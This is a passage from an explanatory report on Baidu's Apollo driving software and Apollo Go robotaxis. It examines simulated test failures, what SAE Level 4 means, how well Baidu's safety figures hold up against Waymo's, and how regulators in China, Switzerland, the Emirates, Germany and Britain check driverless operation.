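At least 407 of the 520 failures therefore involved no collision. Some came from very small details. To change lanes, Apollo checked that the centres of the two lanes were no further apart than half the lanes' combined width plus a 0.3-metre buffer. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit was 3.8 metres. In one test the centres were 3.88 metres apart, so Apollo would not change lanes and never reached its destination. It also did not notify the driver.

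In another case, Apollo stopped at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car. After the front of the car had crossed the line, a change of route erased Apollo's planning history. Apollo then classified the situation as ordinary lane following, but only the stop-sign scene could remove the wall, so the car never moved again. The researchers fixed both faults and two others, with no apparent side effects.

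One of the collisions also involved perception. Apollo did not reliably detect a stationary vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. Apollo needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but it still crashed because the path calculation favoured a comfortable ride and prevented full braking. If the simulator had supplied exact positions, Apollo might have slowed earlier and the planning fault might have gone unnoticed.

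The 12 types that Chen, Zhang and colleagues found are not comparable with the 15 causes in *SafePlanner*, because the types group collisions by how the vehicles moved and the causes group failures by where the fault lay in the code. The proportion of tests that failed isn't a crash rate, since both methods are designed to produce scenarios likely to cause failures. By contrast, *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that Apollo drove safely in all three scenarios that researchers took from highD, a collection of recorded motorway traffic. Three scenarios are too few to show that Apollo is safe, but the result illustrates how much the choice of scenarios affects test results.

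### What the tests show about a robotaxi

A fault in Apollo 7.0 may not exist in a later public version. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) compared three releases and found that safety scores improved markedly between 7.0 and 8.0, which fixed 52 problems in planning and eight in control. Version 9.0 changed the planning and control algorithms very little. Researchers still use old versions, partly because their tools and earlier comparisons depend on them. For their 2026 study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used 7.0, which is four major releases behind 11.0.

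Even a fault in 11.0 would be little evidence of a fault in an RT6 unless Baidu used the same code there with similar settings. The lane-change failure depended on a 0.3-metre buffer, which Baidu could have changed years ago in its own cars. An RT6 might also have a separate emergency braking system that would prevent some of the simulated collisions. Baidu likewise could not cite a flawless test of the public code as evidence for Apollo Go. Finding one of these faults in a robotaxi would not by itself change the car's level.

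The tests are more useful as evidence about planning software. They show that rules which work separately can fail in combination, as those for the stop sign and the change of route did, and that getting stuck, like crashing, is a common failure. The 157 emergency failures are the most relevant to Level 4. In 65 of them, Apollo's planned pull-over spot kept changing. Apollo also failed to pull over in 25 cases when it started from a junction, and in 13 because of an obstacle. In the other 54, it didn't stop in time.

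These figures give a regulator good reason to ask Baidu how an RT6 chooses a stopping place when traffic keeps moving, and whether it can clear a junction before it stops. They do not show how often an RT6 would fail to reach the roadside, and there is no evidence that any of these faults caused the Wuhan stoppage.

### Why the code has no level by itself

SAE levels apply to features of a driving automation system, which consists of hardware and software. Suppose three companies download Apollo 11.0. One builds a delivery cart for a closed campus, with backup brakes, and designs it to reach a safe stop unaided after any failure that calls for one. Another sells a car that steers itself while its driver watches the road. The third runs a shuttle that does all the driving but needs a remote driver to bring it to safety after some faults. The cart is Level 4, the car is Level 2 and the shuttle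 is Level 3, even if their planning code is identical.

J3016 bases levels on design intent, and it allows an unfinished prototype to take the level of the product it will become. Baidu's intent to design Apollo for Level 4 doesn't give the public code a level in this way, because other people decide what the product will be, including the vehicle, the ODD and what happens after a failure. Baidu can accurately describe Apollo as software intended for Level 4 vehicles, and researchers could use the same phrase along with the version number.

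The Level 4 description came from Baidu, not from researchers. Baidu used it for version 3.0, and it markets a research platform and a taxi service under one name. This helps it attract developers, while the disclaimer leaves them with the risk. Readers would be wrong to treat a simulated crash as a robotaxi's fault, but Baidu would have little cause to complain if they did.

Some people build vehicles from the code. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes a Hongqi electric car fitted with Apollo, which researchers used to record lidar data on a campus. If they developed this setup into a feature for regular use, they could answer SAE's five questions about it. Another team could install the same software in the same model of car, answer the questions differently, and reach a different level.

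## What Apollo Go's driving record can show

Baidu's robotaxis have given the public more than 23 million rides, and the record of those rides is better evidence about the cars than any test of the public Apollo code. It is relevant both to whether the cars drive without a human and to whether they drive safely, which are separate questions.

A car's SAE level is separate from how well it drives. A car that can always bring itself to a safe stop is Level 4 even if it often scrapes the kerb, and a Level 2 car with an attentive driver may go for years without an accident. Kilometres driven with an empty driver's seat are evidence that Apollo Go's cars are Level 4, although someone could be driving them remotely. Crash rates are evidence of how safely the cars drive, but Baidu publishes very little about crashes compared with the plentiful figures it gives for kilometres.

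### Baidu's totals and safety claims

In early November 2026, Lucia put Apollo Go's fully driverless distance at 240 million kilometres, the total Baidu had given in August. The 390 million in Baidu's third-quarter results also includes trips with a person on board to supervise. The third-quarter figures that 杨 reported do not include a driverless total, but it can be estimated from earlier growth. In February, 190 million of the 300 million kilometres were driverless, according to *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (CleanTechnica, 2026). Both totals grew by about 50 million kilometres between February and August, so nearly all of the added distance was driverless. If the same was true of the roughly 40 million kilometres added since the August results, the driverless total had reached about 280 million by the end of October.

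A safety record should use the driverless total, because a safety operator may have prevented crashes during the other trips. Baidu tends to use the larger total, which includes supervised trips. The Apollo Go website claims over 330 million kilometres "without a single major accident", a distance that must include much supervised driving. An earlier version of the claim, in Fortune (2025), was over 200 million kilometres without "a single major casualty", which is a different measure because a major accident can happen without one.

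Baidu does not define "major". Under China's regulations on workplace accidents, the word means at least ten deaths, or a comparable number of serious injuries or amount of damage. Baidu surely uses a lower threshold, but a reader cannot tell whether an accident that broke someone's leg would count.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, went further on 17 November, telling a business summit in Shenzhen that the safety record of robotaxis was about ten times that of human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). He was talking about robotaxis in general, though the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) applies the figure to Apollo Go. Neither report includes data to support it.

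Helen Pan's *Reimagining Mobility*, a set of undated slides by the head of Baidu Apollo's American business, gives the same ratio of ten. Their totals suggest that the slides are from 2025, when Apollo Go had driven 170 million kilometres. The distance has more than doubled since then, but the ratio is still ten. A ratio calculated from crash counts would probably have changed a little.

Pan's slides also put insurance claims at one-fourteenth of a "human benchmark". This figure is more promising because insurers keep careful records, but the slides omit the number of claims, which drivers were in the comparison, and whether the ratio is per car or per kilometre. A taxi drives much farther in a year than a private car, so the choice between per car and per kilometre could change the ratio severalfold.

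The most specific figure is one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres, which the newsletter article *Baidu and the Global Competition for Robotaxis* attributes to Baidu. The figure has a countable event and a distance but no time period, and it is unclear whether Baidu counts airbags in other people's vehicles.

Apollo Go's official safety page, *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility*, gives no crash figures. It also reports other figures carelessly, putting non-fatal road injuries worldwide at 200 million to 500 million, ten times the range in Pan's slides, although both cite the World Health Organization.

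### Known collisions

In July 2024 an Apollo Go car in Wuhan had a minor collision with a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light, according to FintecDaily. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, also lists the case, and its *Entity* page for Baidu describes the car as "allegedly involved".

Chinese media reported in August 2025 that an Apollo Go car had fallen into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board, who was reportedly unhurt. The cause is not well established. If the ADS failed to detect the pit, the fault was in ordinary driving and not in the fallback, because nothing would have triggered the fallback. That would be a serious safety failure, but it would not make the car Level 3.

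The other serious case is the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026, when other vehicles hit some of the stationary cars. The same articles sometimes mention a worse crash in Zhuzhou in December 2025, when a robotaxi trapped a pedestrian underneath it. That robotaxi was not Baidu's. FintecDaily identifies the operator as Hello, another Chinese company.

These cases are not a complete count of Apollo Go's crashes. At one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres, Apollo Go would have had about 24 in 240 million driverless kilometres, and hardly any of those can have made the news. Baidu's airbag rate is compatible with its claim of no major accidents only if a crash can set off an airbag without being major. That is a reasonable use of "major", but the claim then leaves out most of the crashes an outsider could learn from.

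### What a record without deaths can prove

No death in an Apollo Go crash appears to be on public record. If there have been none in 240 million driverless kilometres, that limits how dangerous the cars can be.

Let *r* be the true number of fatal crashes per kilometre and *d* the distance driven. If such crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−*rd*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability at 5%. Then *rd* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, and the limit is

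*r* = 3/*d* = 3/240 million, or 1.25 per 100 million kilometres.

If Apollo Go has driven the estimated 280 million kilometres without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate is about 1.1 per 100 million kilometres. A higher rate would have produced at least one fatal crash more than 95% of the time.

For a rough comparison, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024, or 0.75 per 100 million kilometres. (This counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, but most fatal crashes kill one person.) Apollo Go's upper limit is higher, so its clean record does not yet show that its cars kill fewer people than American drivers do. A fleet as deadly as those drivers would average 1.8 deaths over 240 million kilometres and have about a one in six chance of having none.

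To show at the same confidence that its cars have fewer than 0.75 deaths per 100 million kilometres, Baidu would have to drive 3/0.75 × 100 million = 400 million kilometres without a death. With one death, it would need about 630 million. At the third quarter's pace of 34 million kilometres, and if nearly all of that was driverless, Baidu could reach 400 million in about a year. To show from deaths alone that its cars are ten times safer, it would need 4 billion kilometres, which would take about 27 years.

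A Chinese death rate would be a fairer comparison, and it may well be higher. If human drivers on comparable Chinese roads caused 1.5 deaths per 100 million kilometres, 200 million kilometres would be enough, and Apollo Go would already have passed the test. No reliable rate seems to exist for the streets of Wuhan or Shenzhen, so the result depends heavily on the rate assumed.

The formula also assumes that today's cars are as dangerous as those of 2022. Baidu keeps changing the software, and according to Lucia each new version of the driving model needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average. At Baidu's airbag rate, that distance would produce 0.07 deployments. A version with ten times that rate would still have an even chance of finishing its road tests without setting off an airbag.

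Failures are also not always independent, as the Wuhan stoppage showed. A hundred cars with the same fault on the same evening could do more harm than years of unrelated mistakes, and a clean record up to that evening would not show that risk.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Because deaths are so rare, Waymo mostly compares less severe crashes. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles (about 354 million kilometres) in five areas of the United States up to the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

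Waymo divides its number of crashes by its miles driven and compares the result with the rate for human drivers on surface streets, meaning ordinary roads rather than freeways. The comparison has to allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report to the police, since a robotaxi company knows about nearly all of its own. Waymo's safety website also shows 95% confidence intervals and estimates how many crashes its cars avoided. It estimates 47 fewer serious-injury crashes, or about three where human drivers would have had 50. Although three is a small number, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

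A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers less driving, 56.7 million miles. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) reports reductions of 82% to 92% in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The article also reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes, which seems to be a misreading. In Waymo's published tables, 96% is the reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and the reduction in all injury crashes is a little over 80%.

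The tables divide crashes into 11 types, and Waymo's improvement over the human benchmark varies between them. In one edition, Waymo's cars had ten injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a human benchmark of 262. For rear-end collisions the numbers were 57 and 102, a much smaller improvement. A careful robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

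This analysis calls for caution because Waymo employs the people who do it. But Waymo also publishes the underlying data by city for download and reports individual crashes to NHTSA. One report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, describes a collision in Las Vegas in July 2026. A Waymo car was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit it from behind, struck a utility pole and rolled back into the Waymo car. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The report gives the Waymo car's direction, its turn signal and the points of contact, and records that the Level 4 ADS was engaged.

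Baidu publishes little of this.

| Data | Waymo | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | By city | Overall total |
| Crashes by severity | Serious injury, any injury, airbag | One airbag rate |
| Crashes by type and road user | 11 types, by city | None known |
| Accounts of individual crashes | Reports to NHTSA | None known |
| Comparison with human drivers | Method, benchmark and confidence intervals | Ratios without a method |
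| How often remote staff step in | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Baidu reports one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles, without defining which deployments it counts. *Baidu and the Global Competition for Robotaxis* compares this with 0.35 for Waymo, which makes Baidu's cars look about twice as safe, though it warns that the two rates are hard to compare. Waymo's usual rate includes crashes in which the airbag was in the other vehicle. An earlier edition of Waymo's data gives that rate as 0.31, but only 0.06 for airbags in Waymo's own cars. If Baidu also counts only airbags in its own cars, its rate is more than twice Waymo's 0.06.

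If Baidu defined its airbag figure, it could make a strong safety case from airbag deployments much sooner than from deaths. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 1.66 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle. At that rate, they would have had nearly 250 such crashes in 240 million kilometres, compared with about 24 for Apollo Go. The ratio is about ten, but Baidu has not said whether its slogan comes from such a calculation, and an American benchmark would be a poor one for China.

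### Roads, speed and fault

The human crash rate varies widely from place to place. In the same edition of Waymo's data, human drivers had 2.04 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.91 in San Francisco. A robotaxi company that only matched human drivers in Phoenix would report a reduction of almost 75% if it used San Francisco's benchmark. Smith warns that Wuhan and San Francisco differ so much in density, road types and driving behaviour that some direct comparisons are difficult.

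The mix of roads matters within a city too. Expressways have no pedestrians and few junctions, so they tend to have fewer injury crashes per kilometre, though the crashes can be severe. Apollo Go has used both kinds of road since at least its extension to Wuhan's airport, which S&P Global described as the first Chinese autonomous service to link urban roads with highways. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million kilometres on city streets and one on expressways, the right benchmark for a fleet that drove half its distance on each would be 2.5. A fleet that only matched human drivers would look 37.5% safer if it were compared with the rate for city streets.

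Speed is harder to account for, because driving slowly does make a car safer. According to Fortune (2024), Wuhan residents nicknamed the cars "silly radishes", a play on the service's Chinese name, partly because they were slow, and complained that they caused traffic jams. By early 2025, Smith found them nearly as fast as a human-driven taxi. A lower crash rate at low speed prevents injuries, but it doesn't show that the ADS is better at noticing hazards, and the benefit could shrink if Baidu made the cars faster to please customers.

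Waymo counts a crash no matter who caused it, so its total includes the Las Vegas collision even though the SUV hit Waymo's car from behind. An insurance comparison may treat fault differently, because a claim against a company's liability policy usually depends on the company being at least partly responsible. Pan's slides do not specify which claims Baidu counted.

Leaving out crashes that other people caused would hide some of the failures that matter most here, even if it may seem fair to Baidu. The pedestrian in Wuhan was crossing on red. The drivers who hit stationary Apollo Go cars in March may have been legally at fault for following too closely or not looking, but those collisions would not have happened if the cars had stopped somewhere safer. A count of crashes regardless of fault would include all of these, and a second count could cover only the crashes for which Baidu was to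 blame.

### Disengagements and simulated kilometres

Before robotaxis ran without anyone at the wheel, people often judged them by disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated mode switches off because of a failure or because the test driver has to take over for safety. Companies testing in California had to report disengagements to the DMV each year. Baidu reported the lowest rate for 2019, with six in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles, but over about 1.45 million miles.

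Six disengagements are too few to rank Baidu against Waymo. The 95% range for a count of six runs from about two to 13, so Baidu's underlying rate could have been between one disengagement in 8,000 miles and one in 49,000. Waymo's rate is well inside that range.

More seriously, a takeover depends on the driver as well as the car. The safety driver on a Baidu test ride told TechNode (2020) that "our top priority is zero accidents on the road". Such a driver may take over at a junction that the car could have handled, while a bolder driver would let it continue. A company can improve its figures by choosing emptier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, though waiting longer makes testing more dangerous.

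A system's disengagement rate does not show its SAE level either. An early Level 4 prototype may need help every few kilometres, far more often than a mature Level 2 system on a clear motorway. Baidu reported "zero intervention" on at least 40 trips for invited passengers in Dubai, which Liang Zhang described to Kumar as "quite perfect". By the same rule of three divided by the number of attempts, 40 trips without intervention are compatible with a system that needs help on roughly one trip in 14. Once the safety driver has left the car, nobody on board can disengage the system, and the nearest equivalent is a takeover by remote staff.

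Simulated distance has a different weakness. Baidu says its Apollo World simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Baidu equates this to about three years of testing by one car with a safety driver, but it is less than a third of the roughly 370,000 kilometres a day that Apollo Go's real fleet averaged in the third quarter.

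A simulator's value depends on the situations engineers choose rather than the distance driven. They can repeat a near miss a thousand times with small changes, which they could never do on a public road. Because the situations are chosen, simulated kilometres cannot go into the formula for deaths. Ten thousand kilometres of empty road at noon would add to the total without teaching engineers anything, while a few hundred metres with a child behind a parked van might expose a fatal fault. Researchers testing the public Apollo code got hundreds of collisions or none, depending on the scenarios they chose.

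A simulator can also be wrong about the world. Baidu trained Apollo World on more than a billion frames that it considers valuable, according to Lucia, but events the company has never recorded are the hardest to reproduce faithfully. Liang Wang calls the model "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety". Baidu built the model and chose its tests, and outsiders have not seen the results.

Simulation could have a narrower use in assessing the car's level of automation. Baidu could cut the simulated connection in every tunnel and on every ramp in its territory and see where the car stops. That would reveal gaps in the fallback, provided the simulated car fails the same way as a real one.

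### Records that would count against Level 4

More crashes would weaken Baidu's safety claim but not its Level 4 claim. Logs showing that people drove the cars remotely during fallback could weaken the Level 4 claim even if nobody had ever been hurt, without weakening the safety claim.

A log entry might show that a car on an expressway lost a sensor it needed and requested help, and that a remote driver took over within seconds and steered it to the shoulder. On its own, this entry is compatible with Level 4. A second entry might show the same fault, but with nobody answering the request. If the car reached the shoulder by itself, the remote driver in the first case wasn't necessary. If it sat in the fast lane until someone answered, even though its brakes, steering and cameras worked, the system probably relied on remote help.

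The most informative entries are those in which help came late or not at all. For each, an auditor would want to know whether the ADS was engaged, whether the car was within its ODD, what the system detected and when, where the car stopped, and who moved it next. Xu Zhipeng, an industry analyst quoted by FintecDaily, expects crash investigators to need much of the same information. Baidu could also report which layer of its six-layer strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition the car used.

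A single bad entry in the record could reflect a defect, but a pattern would be harder to explain that way. If cars on one bridge waited for a remote driver month after month, and Baidu kept routing cars over it without changing the software, reliance on the remote driver would have become part of the design.

Good logs would support Baidu's claim but not quite prove it. Even if 1,000 unanswered faults all ended in safe stops, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Level 4 requires a design that covers every case in the ODD, apart from rare catastrophic failures. Smith says similarly that a few of his rides could show that a system is unsafe, but never that it is safe.

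Baidu could test what its cars do when remote staff miss a call, without waiting for that to happen in service. It could disconnect cars on a closed road, at expressway speed and with traffic in the next lane, and publish where each one stopped.

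## What regulators check before they permit Level 4 driving

Apollo Go has permits in China, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, but a permit supports a Level 4 claim only if the authority looked at how the car stops when something goes wrong. Many authorities accept the manufacturer's level and then check other things, such as how far the cars have driven, their insurance and the number of remote staff. Nan Yang, the Baidu vice-president in charge of its overseas driving business, called the Swiss permit "a strong validation of our technology", according to Electrek's *Baidu Apollo Go wins Level 4 robotaxi approval in Switzerland as AmiGo* (2026).

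### China's version of the levels

China's national taxonomy, GB/T 40429-2021, took effect in March 2022 and also has six levels. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, since mandatory ones are labeled only "GB". *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on the Newly Possible website, describes the taxonomy as broadly parallel to J3016 and the foundation of Chinese law on automated driving. The guide's compiler built it with several language models and checked it with help from experts in China, but warns readers to rely on the official documents.

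The Chinese and SAE taxonomies have the same requirements for Level 4 but differ at the lower levels. China calls Level 0 "emergency assistance", which describes a car with automatic emergency braking better than SAE's "No Driving Automation". Up to Level 2, the driver and the system share the work of watching and responding under the Chinese standard, whereas under SAE's the driver is responsible for it. The Chinese standard requires a Level 3 system to act to reduce the risk if the user ignores a request to take over, which SAE allows but does not require.

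The Chinese rules also define a system's limits more broadly, as "design operating conditions" that combine the ODD with the state of the vehicle and the people in it. If a manufacturer included seat belt use in these conditions, an unbuckled passenger could put a robotaxi outside them even on a dry, empty road.

Chinese authorities mostly use the levels to define which vehicles a rule covers, which is one of the uses SAE intended. Chongqing's motorway test rules, *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）* (2026), apply to cars at Level 3 or above, as defined in GB/T 40429. Shenzhen's registration rules cover Levels 3 and 4. In both cities, a car's level determines which procedure it goes through, and the manufacturer normally supplies that level.

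### How cities remove the safety operator

The national government has been more cautious than the cities, which allow Apollo Go's cars to run with nobody in the driver's seat. In November 2023, four ministries invited manufacturers of Level 3 and Level 4 cars to apply for a pilot on public roads. The pilot required a safety officer in the driver's seat throughout, according to 段志超, 王雨婷 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. By the end of 2025, two Level 3 models had conditional product approval, according to Xinhua's *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (2026), which mentions no Level 4 model.

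The cities remove the operator in stages. Shenzhen, where Apollo Go's driverless orders have grown quickly, has a district called Pingshan that publishes unusually precise thresholds. Under rules from May 2026, a company generally needs:

- 15,000 km of road tests in the district before its first trips with an empty driver's seat, which up to five matching cars can share;
- 8,000 km of driverless tests before it starts driverless demonstrations;
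- 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstrations by each car before that car can join a paid driverless pilot.

These distances are small for Baidu, whose Apollo Go fleet covers 15,000 kilometres in about an hour. They are also a weak test of the fallback, because faults that require it are rare. If a car needed to perform the fallback once every 10,000 kilometres, a company driving the minimum distance would see it once or twice before the operator got out. Even 15,000 kilometres with no failure would be compatible with one failure every 5,000 kilometres, by the same rule of three that applies to deaths.

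A better method is to cause faults deliberately. Shanghai's technical scheme for testing cars without a safety operator, *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案* (2023), covers highly automated cars that have completed tests with an operator. It includes test methods and sets requirements for detecting failures, responding to them and carrying out a minimal risk strategy, the Chinese term for the manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. A car that passed would have shown at least some of the abilities a Level 4 claim implies.

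Beijing has drafted something similar. *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, a proposed standard from 北京市市场监督管理局 for tests on closed courses, includes tests of emergency avoidance and minimal risk strategy, driverless operation, and communication between car and cloud. The communication test is the most relevant to what seems to have happened in Wuhan. According to the agency's drafting note, a Baidu company helped draft the standard, as did its competitors Pony AI and WeRide. The companies know best how the cars fail, but they have an interest in tests that their cars can pass. Police and transport research institutes and several universities also took part, which should limit that problem.

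### Remote staff as a condition of the permit

Shanghai replaced its general rules for testing and demonstration in October 2026. Under the new rules, a Level 4 car with no operator on board must immediately carry out a minimal risk strategy if it breaks down, leaves its design operating conditions or cannot continue driving. A remote safety officer assists or takes emergency measures. If the car still cannot move, the company has 15 minutes to send someone. In an earlier incident in Wuhan, a passenger waited on an expressway for much longer than 15 minutes before the car moved.

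Shanghai's rule makes the car responsible for the first response, as a Level 4 design should. But "emergency measures" could include driving the car remotely, so the rule could still allow some designs that rely on a person.

Shanghai requires one remote safety officer per car by default. With approval, one officer can oversee up to three cars. At the default ratio, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs 1,000 officers on duty, as many people as an ordinary taxi fleet. That would remove much of the commercial reason for driverless cars, so the city evidently intends the default ratio as a starting point.

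The ratio also makes permits harder to interpret, because a Level 4 fleet and a Level 3 fleet with remote drivers could both satisfy it. An outsider who saw the full control room could not tell from it which one the city had approved.

Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, deals with this better in rules that took effect in September 2026. The rules require at least one officer for every three cars, and each officer must have 40 hours of training and 50 hours of practice at remote control. The cars must also have backup systems that can reach a minimal risk condition after a system failure, a break in communications or an exit from the design operating conditions. A car that fully met the backup requirement would not need the officers for its fallback.

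### China's mandatory standard

China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, after a week of public comment on the final draft in June. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported on 1 September that the full text was available. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking, and it replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

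Sun Hang, chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute and one of the drafters, explained the fallback rules in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). A Level 3 system's minimal risk strategy should aim to stop the car at the roadside, where it does not obstruct traffic. A Level 4 system should aim to reach a safe area clear of traffic, which Sun called a higher requirement.

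This is close to the minimum requirement that Smith wanted SAE to add to the minimal risk condition. An RT6 that could still drive but stopped in the middle lane of a ring road would have fallen far short of the aim. Ji Xuehong, an academic at North China University of Technology, also interpreted the rule as requiring cars to pull over instead of stopping in the road, in 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026).

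However, the standard sets an aim, which is weaker than requiring a result, and it presumably has to allow some stops in the lane. How much it restrains companies will depend on when inspectors accept that a car had no better option.

数智研究社, the commentary that blamed the Wuhan stoppage on a lost cloud connection, reported in July that the final draft required the car's own system to respond sensibly when communications were unstable or remote assistance failed, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. If the final standard kept that rule, the law settles Smith's question, because a Level 4 car that waited in danger for a remote driver would be illegal to sell. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final standard, but Sun did not mention the rule about lost connections. Sun said that a Level 4 system must not depend on a driver "in the vehicle" as its backstop,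 which does not cover remote staff in a support centre.

The rules for Level 3 suggest that the omission matters less than it seems. Sun said that a Level 3 system must check that the driver is in the driver's seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also judge whether the driver could take over, using at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and make each judgement within 30 seconds. A remote driver would fail the seat check, so the Chinese standard seems to exclude the driverless Level 3 car that SAE allows. If Baidu's cars turned out to rely on remote drivers, Baidu could not simply reclassify them as Level 3 in China.

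*自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (北京青年报, 2026) describes a three-part inspection. Inspectors first examine whether the manufacturer can manage safety from design to cars already on the road. They then check the manufacturer's safety file for the product. Finally, an independent laboratory tests the system on a track, on public roads and in simulation, following three existing national standards. The manufacturer must also have run its own tests of all three kinds. The overall benchmark is a qualified, attentive driver, and the system must not expose passengers or other road users to unreasonable risk.

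Under GB 44721, the manufacturer still chooses the level, but the choice brings requirements, which it does not under J3016. A company that applies for approval of a Level 4 system will have to show a laboratory that the system meets the Level 4 rules. The company must also tell users the system's level, abilities and limits, for example on its website or a screen in the car.

None of this applies to Apollo Go yet, and official summaries do not give a date by which cars already in service must comply. The standard could reach robotaxis through local rules, for example in Shanghai. The city's new rules require cars in commercial operation to be in the industry ministry's product catalogue, so a company that wants to move beyond demonstrations there will need national approval.

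### What happens after the permit

Chinese authorities have also begun to check claims about automation after cars go on sale or into service. In August 2026, four agencies started a one-year inspection campaign that covers, among other things, whether marketing matches what a vehicle can do. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes that provides for remedies when a company misrepresents a vehicle's level of automation. Someone who relied on "Level 4" in an advertisement could therefore challenge the claim in court.

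The same guidance allows courts to demand complete driving records from manufacturers and operators if needed to establish the cause of a crash. A separate mandatory standard, in force since January 2026, governs how automated vehicles store these records. If the owners of cars that hit stationary robotaxis in Wuhan sue, they might therefore obtain information that neither Baidu nor the city has published.

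A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in the legislature in August 2026, goes further. It would require manufacturers to disclose their cars' design operating conditions truthfully, which would fill many gaps in what is known about Apollo Go's ODD. It would also hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated function was on, unless that company proves otherwise. Before approval, each vehicle would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules. That test would be useful, but a car could pass it and still have no safe way to stop after a failure.

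In October the industry ministry published draft rules for blue-green lamps that would come on when a Level 3 or higher system was driving and go out when it stopped. Nobody could switch them by hand. If the system counts as off when a remote driver takes over, pedestrians would see the lamps go out. The proposed start date is January 2028.

### Switzerland and the Emirates

Swiss road tests of AmiGo, the service that Apollo Go runs with PostBus, began on 1 June 2026. On 12 June, Baidu announced that the Federal Roads Office had granted a special permit for Level 4 operation. The permit covers about 80 square kilometres in the cantons of St. Gallen, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. According to Electrek, it confirms that the vehicles and their driving system meet Swiss safety and quality requirements.

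The permit does not allow the vehicles to run without a safety operator. A trial with a closed group of users comes next, followed by the first driverless rides "once all safety evidence is fully provided", and then regular service in 2027. The office's director, Jürg Röthlisberger, described the permit as a framework for "learning from operations for the next steps".

Electrek's headline calls this a "Level 4 robotaxi approval", which is fair in SAE's terms because a prototype takes the level of the finished design. But Swiss officials have not yet permitted the car to drive with an empty seat. A reader could easily conclude from the headline that they had confirmed the car needs no human. The approval will be worth much more to Baidu when the office permits an empty seat, particularly if it publishes the evidence that persuaded it.

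Abu Dhabi and Dubai have gone further than Switzerland by allowing Apollo Go to operate commercially without a human operator on board. In Dubai, a 2023 law makes the Roads and Transport Authority responsible for licensing autonomous vehicles, which must pass its technical inspection. Neither emirate seems to have published what its officials tested or how the cars performed. The permits show that both governments accepted the risk, but not whether they did so because the cars handle their own failures or because they trust Baidu's remote staff to deal with them.

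### Germany and Britain

German and British laws for driverless vehicles do not depend on SAE levels. Baidu and Lyft announced in 2025 that they wanted to bring Apollo Go to both countries, and tests in London have begun.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed cars with an "autonomous driving function" in approved areas since 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the relevant state's authorities approve the area. A technical supervisor must be available during operation. This person can switch the function off or authorise a manoeuvre the car proposes when it is stuck, but does not have to watch the car continuously.

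The Act is precise on the points in dispute over Apollo Go. It defines the minimal risk condition as a stop with the hazard lights on in the safest possible place, given the traffic. The vehicle must be able to reach that condition unaided, even if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. A separate German ordinance, in effect since December 2025, covers remote driving. In Germany, Baidu would therefore have to prove that its cars can cope without the remote drivers it employs in Wuhan, or apply under that ordinance.

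Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" with two parts. The manufacturer must have designed the vehicle to travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. J3016 has only the first part, since a defect does not automatically change a vehicle's level. A car that was designed to pull over but could not do so might fail the British test.

The Act also defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The Act does not limit this to people inside the car. If Apollo Go's remote operators watch the cars so that they can take over at once, as Chinese rules encourage them to do, that could count against Apollo Go in Britain. Waymo would have less difficulty because its staff answer requests rather than watch the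 cars.

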